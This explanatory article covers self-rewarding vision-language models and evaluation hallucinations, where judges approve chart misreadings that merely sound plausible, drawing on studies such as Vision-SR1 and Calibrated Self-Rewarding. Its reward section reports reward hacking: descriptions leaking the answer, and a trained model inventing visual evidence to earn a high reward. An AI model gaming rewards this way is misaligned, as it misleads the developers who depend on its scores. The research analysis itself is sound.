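# Self-rewarding vision-language models and evaluation hallucinations

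## What are self-rewarding vision-language models and evaluation hallucinations?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an artificial intelligence model that takes images and text and produces text. Developers improve such a model by scoring its answers and training it to produce more like the high-scoring ones. The scores usually come from people, from datasets with known answers, or from a separate scoring model. A self-rewarding VLM scores its own answers to questions about images and learns from those scores. This saves human labour, but it only works if the scores are mostly right. An evaluation hallucination is a wrong judgment based on what the text makes plausible instead of what the image shows.

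Suppose a bar chart shows how many umbrellas a shop sold each month, and the bar for March reaches 40. The question is how much money the shop took in March, the month of its spring sale, if every umbrella cost 5 dollars. The right answer is 200 dollars, but a model writes that the March bar reads 60 and multiplies by 5 to get 300 dollars. A critic, which may be the same model under a different prompt, then reviews the solution. It finds that the price matches the question, the multiplication is right, and high sales are plausible in a sale month. It approves an answer that is 100 dollars too high because it doesn't check the bar's height in the chart.

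Current models seldom misread a bar as plain as this one. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) tested two fairly small models on 5,932 questions about clean synthetic bar charts, and both read about 97% of the bars correctly. A model still has to match the name in the question to the legend and the label, find the top of the right bar, and convert that height into a number using the axis. When the researchers changed only the scale of the axis, one model read both versions of the chart correctly in just 72% of cases and the other in 85%.

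Leading models make the umbrella error on harder charts. Garre, Mutty and colleagues (2026), in *Chartography*, tested 30 configurations of these models on 100 charts from medicine, engineering, finance and similar fields. They kept only tasks that at least one leading model had already failed, so low scores were expected. The best configuration in July 2026 passed 45.0% of trials. When a model failed, it had often used the correct formula and procedure but misread one value. They note that this error is easy to miss on inspection because most of the steps are right.

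### From pixels to reasoning steps

A VLM has a vision encoder, which turns the image into lists of numbers called vectors, and a language model, which writes the text. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) describes the encoder of a recent model, Qwen3.8. The encoder cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector, and lets the patches exchange information through a series of layers. It then merges each two-by-two block of patches into one "visual token", which covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The language model receives these tokens and the words of the question in its context, the material it works from. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors in the Qwen 2.5 family go in "like the embedding of any other token".

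The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the image, the question and everything written so far. In the umbrella example, once the model has written "the March bar reads 60", that sentence becomes part of the input for every later token.

Visual detail can be lost in the encoder. The AllSpark Team showed a model a photograph of a shoe with four white stripes, where the stripe pattern covered only two visual tokens, and the model counted three. When they enlarged the same photograph fourfold, which added no information but spread the stripes over eight tokens, the model counted four. Detail can also be lost in the language model. In a separate test, the team put between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip ten tokens wide. A simple classifier could recover the right count from the visual tokens every time, but the language model got none right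 once the shapes outnumbered the tokens. The language model had therefore failed to use information that was present in the visual tokens.

A visual premise is a claim about the image that a reasoning step depends on. "The March bar reads 60" is one, and because it is false, it is a perception error. In a reasoning error, the model has the facts right but draws a wrong conclusion from them, for instance by dividing by the price when it should multiply. Wang, Guo and colleagues (*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, 2025) examined 200 errors of a small trained model by hand and classed 67% as perception errors. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) covers 8,573 failures of 24 models and attributes 66% of those on still images to perception, though another model labelled the failures and the tasks were meant to strain visual intuition. *DataVista* (2026), a study of videos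 built around charts, classed 47.5% of 120 errors by Gemini 3.1 Pro as perception errors.

These shares depend heavily on which questions the researchers chose. But pure arithmetic mistakes made up 0.8% of the errors in the *DataVista* breakdown, so a critic that mainly checks arithmetic is checking for mistakes that a strong model rarely makes.

### Rewards, judges and GRPO

A reward is a number assigned to a model's output, and training adjusts the model to raise that number. The model being trained is called the policy when it produces answers. The simplest reward is based on whether the final answer matches a gold answer, which is the reference answer supplied with a dataset. Where no gold answer exists, a judge (or verifier) can score the output. The judge may be a separate model or the policy itself.

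A judge may score the whole answer or each step. One that scores each step is called a process reward model (PRM). Scoring steps is useful because a model can misread an image and still reach the right answer. In *Do You See Me* (2025), human annotators found perception errors in 29% of the responses in which Claude Sonnet 3.5, now an old model, had reached the correct final answer.

Systems also use judges outside training. In best-of-N, a system samples N answers to a question and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes the judge's role here as that of a verifier. A judging error in best-of-N affects one answer, while an error during training changes the model.

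Much current work on training VLMs uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for a text model that solved mathematics problems. For each question the policy produces a group of G answers, and a reward function scores them r₁ to r_G. The advantage of answer i is its score relative to the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

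Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model limit the changes. With a PRM, the method normalises the step scores across the group in the same way, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward.

Suppose the policy answers the umbrella question four times, reading the bar as 60 in three answers and as 40 in one, and multiplies correctly each time. Scoring against the gold answer gives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If a critic that checks only the arithmetic replaces the gold answer, all four answers score 1, every advantage is zero (implementations add a small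 constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero), and the policy learns nothing from the question. A critic that rates 60 as more plausible for a sale month does more harm. It scores the answers 1, 1, 1 and 0, which flips the signs of the advantages, and training pushes the model away from its only correct reading.

### Self-reward, from text to images

The idea of having one model both write responses and grade them comes from text models. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 2 70B, a text model from Meta. For each prompt, the model wrote four candidate responses and graded each from 0 to 5 on written criteria such as relevance, usefulness and clarity. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. The improved model then wrote and graded the next batch.

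Over three versions, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard test of instruction-following, judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.94% to 20.44%. Its grades also agreed more closely with human rankings, but its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. The grading prompt told the model to use web search if needed, but the model could not search, so it could check a response only against what it had learned in training. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) later addressed the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge its solutions step by step.

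In *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024) applied self-rewarding to VLMs and warned that a VLM tends to favour what its language training makes likely over what the image contains. If the same model also picks the better of two answers, this tendency affects its choice too, and the preferences it generates may not reflect the image. They therefore added a separate measure of how well each sentence matched the image.

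More recent systems also write their own questions about unlabelled images, so there are no gold answers. In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) had people check the labels such training produces for 500 questions. The labels were wrong 18% of the time when a model acted as judge and 24% of the time when they were chosen by majority vote among several sampled answers.

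### What counts as an evaluation hallucination

The term "evaluation hallucination" comes from Liu, Xiong and colleagues' November 2025 paper *Agent0-VL*, which proposes giving the judge tools. They argue that self-evaluation in text alone struggles to verify long computations, spatial relations and precise geometry. They also argue that long verbal reasoning pushes the model toward language shortcuts, where it reaches a conclusion from the wording or from background knowledge without using the image.

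They count two kinds of error as evaluation hallucinations. The model may reward "a linguistically plausible yet visually incorrect answer", as when the critic approves 300 dollars. Or it may penalise an answer that is right about the image but seems unlikely from the language alone. A critic would make this second mistake if it marked down the correct 200 dollars on the grounds that a shop should sell more than 40 umbrellas during a sale.

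*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "visual hallucination" for descriptions of content that is not in the image. This is an error in the answer, whereas an evaluation hallucination is an error in the judge's verdict, and either can occur without the other. A judge can correctly reject an answer that gives a hallucinated bar height, or wrongly reject an answer that contains no hallucination. Someone who inspected only the answers would miss the second error. In a self-rewarding model, the two kinds of error are likely to occur together because the same encoder and learned language patterns produce both the answer and the verdict.

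Not every wrong verdict is an evaluation hallucination. A judge may make an arithmetic mistake, or it may look at the chart, itself misread the bar as 60, and approve the solution for that reason, which is a perception error. A wrong verdict fits the definition only if the text, not the image, determined it, and the verdict alone does not show this. To establish the cause, an experimenter has to change the image while keeping the words fixed, or the other way round. The 18% of wrong labels that Heakl and colleagues report includes wrong verdicts of every kind.

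### Three things "text-only" can mean

Critics of self-reward often blame text-only evaluation, but the phrase covers three different arrangements.

In one arrangement, the judge receives the question and the solution but not the image, so it cannot tell whether a bar is at 40 or 60. Better reasoning cannot supply the missing value, and the judge can only assess whether the solution is plausible. This arrangement works well when the judge is given the correct answer. The grader that Garre and colleagues use does not receive the chart, but it does get the gold answer, so it only has to compare two numbers, such as 300 and 200. They consider the missing chart an advantage because the grader cannot substitute its own reading for the expert's. A self-rewarding model without gold answers cannot make this comparison.

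In another arrangement, the judge reads a written description instead of the image, so it depends on that description being accurate and complete. If the description gives March as 60, even a flawless judge will approve the wrong answer, and if it leaves March out, the judge has to guess. Li and colleagues use this substitution on purpose in *Vision-SR1*. Their model describes the image, then answers the question again from the description alone, and the description is rewarded if this second answer matches the gold answer. A description with the misread bar would lead to an answer of 300 dollars and get no reward. Without the gold answer, the second answer could only be compared with the first, and the two would agree because both start from the same misreading.

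In the last arrangement, the judge receives the image but reasons only in words, without cropping, enlarging or measuring anything. The visual tokens may well contain the evidence that the bar stands at 40, so the judge will sometimes catch the error. When it doesn't, the encoder may have blurred the detail, or the language model may have relied on the sentence "the March bar reads 60", which is in its context alongside the image. Garre and colleagues saw something similar in the reasoning of models answering questions about their charts. Longer reasoning often kept an incorrect reading and worked out more of its consequences, when the model needed to look at the chart again. Those models were not judging solutions, but a judge also starts with a misreading in its context when the solution contains one. Changing the image can help here. *ResVision* reports that resizing images to suit the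 encoder, with no further training, raised the average accuracy of four recent models across 29 benchmarks by between 0.73 and 2.66 percentage points.

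## How does a vision-language model reward itself, and why use this?

Developers let VLMs score their own work despite these weaknesses because other sources of scores cost more. In *Seeing with You*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLM for 200 steps, with 384 questions at each step. The model wrote four descriptions of the image for every question, or about 307,000 in one run. Nobody could have graded them in advance, because the model wrote them during training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, call human evaluation at this scale prohibitively expensive.

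### The case for self-judging

Gold answers take less work, since one answer can score any number of attempts at a question. But they do little to improve how a model reads images. Miao's team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, using GRPO and gold answers alone. On a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, this reduced perception errors by only 7.6% and reasoning errors by much more. GPT-5.1 classified the errors. A developer who wants better perception therefore needs some score for the visual part of an answer.

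One option is to have people or a stronger model list the facts in each image, then have a judge check which of those facts an answer contains. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) compares its own method with a reward of this kind. The judge, a text model with 32 billion parameters, receives the list of facts and one answer at a time, but not the image. The reward is the share of listed facts that the answer mentions. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the judge's weights take up 64 gigabytes of memory, on top of what the policy needs. Renting a judge from another company avoids the hardware but adds a charge for every call. Yao and colleagues used a VLM with 235 billion parameters to check their results. They kept it out of training in their experiments on safety questions because they wanted to study the cheap rewards that real systems have to rely on.

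Li and colleagues also object that labels from people or from another model stay fixed while the policy changes. They argue that this mismatch can lead to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without getting better at the task. The argument is stronger for some labels than for others. The gold answer of 200 dollars in the umbrella example stays right however much the policy changes. A list of facts also stays true, but it becomes less useful because once every answer in a group mentions the height of the March bar, they all get the same score for it and the policy learns nothing more from it. A human judgment between two old answers loses its usefulness fastest, since the policy may no longer write anything like either of them.

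Zhou and colleagues looked for this effect in 500 samples. They had GPT-4 turn a model's good responses into bad ones, and compared these with bad responses the model had written itself. Judging by the probabilities it assigned, the model could tell its good responses from GPT-4's bad versions more easily than from its own bad responses. They infer that pairs using GPT-4's versions teach the model less, but they did not test this by training on both kinds of pair.

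In Miao and colleagues' method, the policy scores its own image descriptions by trying to answer questions with them, so the scorer changes along with the policy. The trained model averaged 49.63 on eight visual reasoning tests, compared with 48.22 when a frozen copy of the original model did the scoring. The policy also became a better reasoner than the frozen copy, so the 1.41-point difference may come from having a better scorer as much as from having one that adapts. But a self-judge offers both advantages without training a second model.

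### Calibrated Self-Rewarding

Calibrated Self-Rewarding (Zhou et al., 2024) used LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM that is now old. It is still a useful example because its reward has an explicit formula, with one part from the model itself and one from outside.

For each image and prompt, the model drafts several sentences and scores each one. It keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring sentences, drafts several continuations of each, and repeats this until the responses are complete. It keeps some low-scoring sentences because the method needs bad responses as well as good ones.

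A sentence s gets two scores. The first is the probability that the model itself assigns to the sentence, given the image and prompt x and the words so far:

$$R_T(s) = \prod_{o=1}^{N} P(r_o \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{o-1})$$

Here r₁ to r_N are the tokens of the sentence. The other score comes from CLIP, a separate model that turns images and texts into vectors and gives similar vectors to an image and a text that match:

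$$R_I(s) = \max\bigl(100 \cos(F_I(x_v), F_T(s)),\ 0\bigr)$$

F_I(x_v) is the vector for the image and F_T(s) the vector for the sentence. The cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The reward is a weighted sum:

$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda) R_T(s)$$

The model's own probability is a poor guide to whether a sentence is true. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "the March bar reads 60" and 0.20 to "the March bar reads 40", because it associates sales with high numbers. On R_T alone, the misreading wins. Zhou and colleagues set λ to 0.9. If CLIP gives the two sentences similarities of 0.24 and 0.26, the totals are 0.246 for 60 and 0.254 for 40, and the correct reading wins. If CLIP gives both sentences 0.25, the totals are 0.255 and 0.245, and the misreading wins again. (The example leaves out the factor of 100 in the printed formula.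 The rewards that Zhou and colleagues report are around 0.5, so they seem to have used a smaller scale too.)

The correction therefore works only when CLIP scores the true sentence higher, and CLIP is not a fully independent check. Zhou and colleagues chose a version with the same image encoder as LLaVA-1.5, so both models are likely to miss details that this encoder represents poorly. The label "self-rewarding" also overstates the model's role, since nine-tenths of the weight is on another model's score. The model's own contribution shrinks further in long sentences, because R_T is the product of the token probabilities. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give only 0.12.

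Once the responses are complete, the method adds up each one's sentence scores and pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. It then applies direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring response more likely relative to the lower-scoring one, using the previous version of the model as a reference. The new model writes the next round of responses. Zhou and colleagues did this three times on about 13,000 prompts. Training the 7B model took about three and a half hours on one GPU.

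Averaged over the benchmarks, the 7B model improved by 7.62% in relative terms and the 13B model by 5.25%. Combining the two parts of the reward worked much better than using either alone. The 7B model's average score rose from 66.61 to 68.46 when the reward used only the model's own probabilities, to 67.49 when it used only CLIP, and to 72.39 when it used both.

Zhou and colleagues also tried plain self-judging, in which the model saw two of its own responses and chose the one that was closer to the image and had fewer errors. Going by their published scores, this achieved roughly two-thirds of the calibrated method's average gain. It worked best against invented objects. Before training, 48.8% of the model's captions mentioned something that was not in the picture. Plain self-judging cut this to 24.0%, and the calibrated method cut it to 21.0%. A model trained on human preferences reached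 only 38.7%, though it had one round of training and the other two had three.

On a small set of open-ended questions about images, the plain self-judge lowered the model's score from 63.4 to 61.2, while the calibrated method raised it to 71.1. On GQA, a large set of questions about the contents of photographs, neither method changed the score by more than 0.3 points. More than half of the calibrated method's average gain came from the two measures of invented objects in captions, so the average reflects improvement in describing pictures more than in reasoning from them.

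### Vision-SR1

Li and colleagues dropped the separate similarity model in their system, Vision-SR1. They presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 in *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition and Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*.

The model works through each question twice. With the image in front of it, it writes a description, then its reasoning, then an answer. The prompt asks for a description detailed enough to lead to the correct answer. It then answers again from the question and the description alone, and the description earns a visual reward of 1 if this answer is right and 0 otherwise:

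$$r_{\text{visual}} = \mathbb{1}\left[f_\theta(c, q) = a^*\right]$$

Here c is the description, q the question, f_θ the policy and a\* the gold answer. The answer given with the image earns a reward of its own, and a small format reward, with a weight α between 0 and 1, encourages the required layout:

$$r = r_{\text{visual}} + r_{\text{ans}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{fmt}}$$

A single sum hides which part of a response was good. Suppose the model responds to the umbrella question four times, always in the right format:

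| Response | Visual reward | Answer reward | Advantage from the sum | Visual advantage | Answer advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the bar correctly, answers 200 | 1 | 1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Describes the bar correctly, slips in the multiplication | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Leaves the bar out of the description, answers 200 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Misreads the bar, answers 300 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

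Each advantage in the table is the reward minus the group's average. With the summed reward, the two middle responses both get an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from a good description followed by a wrong answer, or from a useless description followed by a right one. The ICLR version of Vision-SR1 computes separate advantages and token probabilities for the visual reward and the answer reward, then combines them in one training objective. This lets training encourage a good description even when the answer is wrong.

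Li and colleagues trained on about 47,000 questions from 24 public datasets, covering mathematics, science and general images. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same questions with answer rewards but without the visual self-reward. On seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 41.5 before training, 50.7 with answer rewards only, and 52.2 with the self-reward added. All seven scores were 0.4 to 2.6 points higher with the self-reward than without it. With another 7B model, MiMo-VL, the self-reward raised the average from 46.0 to 49.5, and nearly half of that gain came from one test of estimating numbers and quantities.

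The self-reward thus accounts for 1.5 of the 10.7 points that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained. Much of the rest may come from a warm-up before reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on 9,000 worked examples to learn the format. In an earlier version of the paper, which used eight benchmarks instead of seven, the warm-up alone raised the average score from 45.8 to 55.1. Reinforcement learning with answer rewards reached 57.4, and Vision-SR1 reached 58.8.

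Computing the self-reward takes an extra round of answering for each response, but that round doesn't require keeping a second model in memory or processing an image.

Miao and colleagues later tested the published Vision-SR1 models on eight benchmarks, some of them different from those in the original evaluation. The 7B version averaged 44.93, above the untrained model's 42.45 but slightly below the 45.46 of their own GRPO model, which they trained with answer rewards alone. At 3B, Vision-SR1 scored higher than GRPO, 38.81 to 37.97. Their GRPO models had trained on different questions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the self-reward, but they give little reason to expect a large one.

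Their own method gives stronger support for rewarding descriptions. It has the model answer eight times from each description and rewards the share of right answers, so a description that leads to six right answers gets 0.75. For the first 40 steps the model answers without the image, because otherwise it tends to ignore the description. After that it gets both. The full method cut perception errors on the diagram problems by 39.2%, compared with 7.6% for plain GRPO. When they stopped training on the descriptions but kept everything else, the average across their benchmarks fell by 1.44 points, close to the 1.5 points that Li and colleagues found.

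### The Language Shortcut Rate

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether their model had come to rely more on the image, or had only become better at answering. They defined a Language Shortcut Rate (LSR), which counts right answers that come with inadequate descriptions:

$$\text{LSR} = \frac{\text{samples with a correct answer but an insufficient description}}{\text{all samples}}$$

To decide whether a description was sufficient, they gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the description and the question, but not the image. The description passed if Gemini reached the gold answer.

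The self-reward barely changed this rate. The published average for the 7B model fell from 10.1% without the self-reward to 9.8% with it. The rate rose on three of the seven benchmarks: from 5.3% to 6.5% on MMMU (college-level questions), from 10.8% to 13.4% on RealWorldQA (everyday photographs), and from 3.9% to 4.2% on VisNumBench (numbers and quantities). It fell on three others and stayed the same on one. Even the small average improvement is doubtful, because the seven published scores average 8.7% in both cases. The printed averages may include an eighth benchmark that appeared only in the earlier version of the paper. The 3B model improved somewhat more, with its seven scores averaging 9.1% without the self-reward and 8.4% with it.

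This result is weak given how close the measure is to the training reward. The visual reward depends on whether the policy can answer the question from the description, and the LSR is a similar test with Gemini answering instead. A model trained on 47,000 questions to write descriptions sufficient for answering should score higher on the LSR even if its visual perception hasn't improved.

Despite its name, the LSR also doesn't reliably identify language shortcuts. The model has the image while it answers, so it may read the March bar correctly, leave it out of the description, and still answer 200 dollars. The LSR would count this as a shortcut, although the model used the image. It would also miss some real shortcuts, because when the answer is easy to guess from the question, Gemini can guess it too, and the description passes whatever it contains. Li and colleagues have more direct evidence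 from the ViLP benchmark, which pairs each question with images, some of which contradict background knowledge. The 7B model scored 45.1 on ViLP before training, 51.3 with answer rewards and 52.6 with the self-reward.

### How independent is the self-reward?

Li and colleagues describe Vision-SR1 as needing no external visual supervision. That is accurate in the sense that nobody labels the contents of the images. But each of these methods except the plain self-judge takes something from outside the policy:

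| Method | What the policy contributes to the reward | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-judging in the tests of Zhou and colleagues | A choice between two of its responses | Nothing |
| Calibrated Self-Rewarding | The probability of each sentence, with weight 0.1 | CLIP similarity, with weight 0.9 |
| Vision-SR1 | An answer based on its own description | Gold answers |
| The method of Miao and colleagues | Eight answers based on each description | Gold answers and a separate model that checks for leaked answers |
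| The fact-list reward in *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* | Nothing | Gold answers, lists of facts and a 32B judge |

In Vision-SR1, the gold answer decides both the answer reward and the visual reward. For the visual reward, the policy attempts the question again, and its new answer is compared with the gold answer. The policy never judges whether its own description is true. This avoids much of the trouble with self-judging, since the policy can't approve an answer of 300 dollars when the gold answer is 200. But we can learn little from Vision-SR1's results about how a VLM would do on images with no gold answers. Systems built for such images often reward agreement among several sampled answers instead.

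Even with gold answers, the visual reward can go to a false description. Suppose the question is whether the shop sold more than 30 umbrellas in March, and the bar stands at 40. A description that puts the bar at 60 still leads to the correct answer, "yes", and earns the full reward. If the model guessed between "yes" and "no", even an empty description would earn the reward half the time. Yao and colleagues give a similar example in which a trained model answers a question about a chart correctly and gets a high reward, but invents the visual evidence for its answer.

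A description can also earn the reward by giving the answer away. If it includes the fact that the shop took in 200 dollars in March, the model can copy that number without needing the height of the bar. The visual reward then repeats the answer reward and adds no information about perception. The Vision-SR1 prompt does not forbid this. Miao and colleagues consider it a key failure of description-based rewards. Their prompt forbids giving the answer, and a separate 8B model checks for leaks and sets the reward to zero if it finds one. Removing that checker lowered their average score by 0.95 points.

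An accurate description can also get no reward if the model makes an arithmetic mistake on its second attempt. Averaging over eight answers, as Miao's team does, reduces the effect of a single mistake, but it doesn't help when the model lacks the skill to use the information in the description.

To test how well their reward tracked the quality of descriptions, Miao and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate 800 descriptions, four for each of 200 questions, with access to the image. The ratings correlated with the rewards at 0.51. Given two descriptions of the same image, the reward and GPT-5.5 agreed on which was better 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Miao and colleagues take this as support for the reward, but acknowledge that the reward does not directly verify every visual statement.

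Other researchers have added that missing check. *VCap* (2026) trains models to write captions by comparing them with a reference caption. When the two disagree, the reward model checks both against the image and penalises the new caption only if the image contradicts it. Without this step, any hallucination in the reference caption would lower the reward of a model that described the image correctly. *Decoupling Perception from Reasoning for Hallucination-Resistant Video Understanding* (2025) uses a test much like Vision-SR1's, in which a model tries to reach the answer from the descriptions alone. It adds a separate evaluator that compares each description with the part of the video it refers to. With a check like this, a description that puts the March bar at 60 would lose reward even when the final answer was right, provided the evaluator read the bar correctly.

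## When can text alone verify a visual reasoning step?

A judge that doesn't see the image can only guess from the text whether the March bar stands at 40 or 60. Some of its guesses will be right, but its accuracy has a strict upper limit, however skilled the judge is.

### The limit without the image

Let p be the probability that a claim about the image is true, given everything the judge has to go on: the question, the solution and whatever it learned in training. The judge approves the claim with some probability a. Because the judge has no access to the image, a is the same whether the claim is true or false. The judge is right when it approves a true claim or rejects a false one:

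$$P(\text{right}) = a\,p + (1-a)(1-p) = (1-p) + a\,(2p-1)$$

This is a straight line in a, so its highest point is at one end. If p is above one half, the judge does best by always approving, and it is right with probability p. If p is below one half, it does best by always rejecting, and it is right with probability 1 − p. Therefore:

$$P(\text{right}) \le \max(p,\ 1-p)$$

Suppose that, given the wording of the umbrella question, a claim such as "the March bar reads 60" is true 70% of the time. The best policy for a judge that sees only the text is to approve every such claim, which makes it right 70% of the time but catches no errors. If it instead rejects 30% of the claims at random, to match the error rate, it is right only 58% of the time, and 70% of the claims it rejects are true.

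Longer reasoning can't raise the limit because it adds no information about the image. It can only help the judge estimate p. Stricter instructions don't help either, because for any given text the judge approves true and false claims at the same rate. If a developer tries to prevent false approvals by telling the judge to approve only when p is above 0.9, it will reject every claim in this example, including the true ones.

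A text-only judge can do well on a mixed set of claims. Suppose half the claims in a batch are 95% likely to be true given their wording, and the other half are 30% likely. A judge that approves the first half and rejects the second is right 82.5% of the time and catches 93% of the false claims without seeing an image. It also rejects the 24% of true claims that sound unlikely. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that a judge uses the image, and researchers have to remove or change the image to find out.

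### What a description preserves and loses

The same limit applies to a judge that reads a description of the image, but p then also depends on the description. For the claim that the March bar reads 60, p drops to nearly zero if the description correctly gives 40. It stays at 0.7 if the description leaves out March, and rises if the description repeats the misreading.

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much image descriptions leave out. It used 657 images and 33,027 multiple-choice questions about them, excluding questions that a text model could answer better than chance without the image. A VLM described each image without knowing the questions, and a text model, Qwen2.5 72B, tried to answer them from the description. GPT-5 answered nearly 98% of the questions correctly from the images, but accuracy was about 9 points lower when Qwen answered from GPT-5's descriptions.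 The drop was between 9.2 and 16.4 points for the strong commercial models and between 11 and 32.4 points for the open ones. Some of it may reflect mistakes by Qwen, which was slightly worse than GPT-5 at answering from descriptions.

The loss depended on the subject. With GPT-5's descriptions, it was 5.0 points for shopping pages, 6.7 for documents, 11.3 for ordinary photographs and 13.8 for scenes like those a robot has to act in. Product details are easy to put into words, but descriptions more often missed spatial relations, fine attributes and people's actions.

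Longer descriptions helped only up to a point. Increasing the average length from 21 words to 317 raised scores by 33.8 points, but increasing it further to 471 added just 0.35. In one example from *Read Before You Use* (2026), the descriptions left out that someone had crossed out certain dates on a whiteboard, a detail the question depended on. Of 245 cases in which the image held enough information to answer a question, only 60.8% remained fully answerable from one model's descriptions and 67.3% from another's.

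These descriptions had to cover any possible question, whereas a judge's description can focus on the step being checked. When GPT-4o described images from Brazilian university entrance exams for *BLUEX Revisited* (2025), its descriptions tended to be much shorter if it was given the question, probably because it focused on the relevant parts. For the umbrella chart, a focused description might be one sentence giving the height of the March bar. That solves the problem of omission, but the verdict then depends entirely on whether the describing model read the bar correctly.

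### When the judge repeats the misreading

The limit does not apply to a judge that has access to the image, because its approval can depend on whether the claim is true. Such a judge is useful to the extent that it flags wrong readings of the image more often than correct ones.

If a judge checks 1,000 readings, of which 200 are wrong, and flags 10% of the correct ones, it accepts 720 correct readings. The table shows the results for different rates of catching the wrong ones.

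| Wrong readings caught | Wrong readings accepted | All readings accepted | Share of accepted readings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 760 | 5.3% |
| 20% | 160 | 880 | 18.2% |
| 10% | 180 | 900 | 20.0% |

At 80%, the judge removes most of the errors. At 20%, the accepted readings are hardly more accurate than the original 1,000, and two-thirds of the readings it rejects are correct. At 10%, it flags wrong and correct readings equally often, so filtering doesn't improve accuracy.

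A judge that shares the policy's encoder and training is likely to share its misreadings, and so have a low catch rate. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six fairly small open VLMs answer five sets of questions about medical images. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context, with the image but without the gold answer. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and the paper's averages imply that they accepted about 82% of their right ones. If a judge with these rates reviewed the 1,000 readings above, 17.8% of those it accepted would be wrong.

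The models were also especially lenient towards their own mistakes. Jin and colleagues had each model judge wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. Even after they adjusted for some judges being more lenient and some errors more convincing, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. A judge that accepts 60% of other models' errors would therefore accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

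The researchers then had the models answer again without seeing their earlier wrong answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the old error or was compatible with it. The wording of the old answer can't explain this, since the model didn't see it. Some of the repeated errors may come from missing medical knowledge rather than from misreading the image, but a judge with the same gaps will still miss them.

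Medical images are a hard case. In a smaller comparison by the same team, five models accepted wrong answers about general images 22 to 34 percentage points less often than about medical ones. But *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found little benefit from a second look even on everyday subjects. On counting questions where background knowledge misleads models, asking them to double-check their answers raised accuracy by only 2.70 points.

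### How the claim affects the second look

A judge usually reads the claim before giving a verdict, and the claim can influence what it reports seeing. In an extreme case from *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026), the developers of a system for checking claims about videos showed a VLM a frame and a claim, and asked whether the image supported the claim. The model approved all 40 claims, including some that were deliberately false. It approved the claim that a car was blue, giving the claim itself as the reason, although the frame came from an animated film and contained no car. This was a small test with one leading question, so it is evidence about that prompt more than about VLMs in general.

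Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Seeing Is Not Checking*. They inserted one false sentence about the image at the start of the written reasoning of ten open VLMs that reason before they answer. The image stayed available throughout. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and with a true one, so the model was able to see the relevant fact.

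On photographs, the models reached the right answer only 49.8% of the time after the false sentence. A neutral sentence in the same place left accuracy at 94.3%, so the insertion itself did little harm. Even on questions that they normally answered with a probability above 0.99, the models recovered from the false sentence 47.5% of the time.

The researchers also replaced the image with a text passage that stated the true fact. Average recovery on photographs rose from 50% to 86%, so the models could correct a false statement when the evidence against it was in words. The gain was smaller on charts (69% to 79%) and on mathematics problems shown as images (78% to 87%). Lyu and colleagues suggest that a false number often leads to an odd result or contradicts something printed nearby, while a wrong colour is as plausible as the right one.

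This experiment tests a model reviewing its own reasoning, whereas a separate judge normally receives the claim in its prompt. When the researchers moved the false sentence from the reasoning to the user's prompt, recovery on photographs rose from 17% to 64% for Kimi-VL-A3B but fell from 84% to 37% for Gemma-4-26B. Giving the judge a fresh context may therefore reduce the bias in one model and increase it in another. Training can also reduce the bias. After fine-tuning on examples of successful correction, one model's overall recovery rate rose from 61.1% to 88.4%.

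Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer a formula for how text can outweigh an image. They gave four open VLMs a text passage and an image that supported different answers, and modelled each VLM's preference as a sum:

$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

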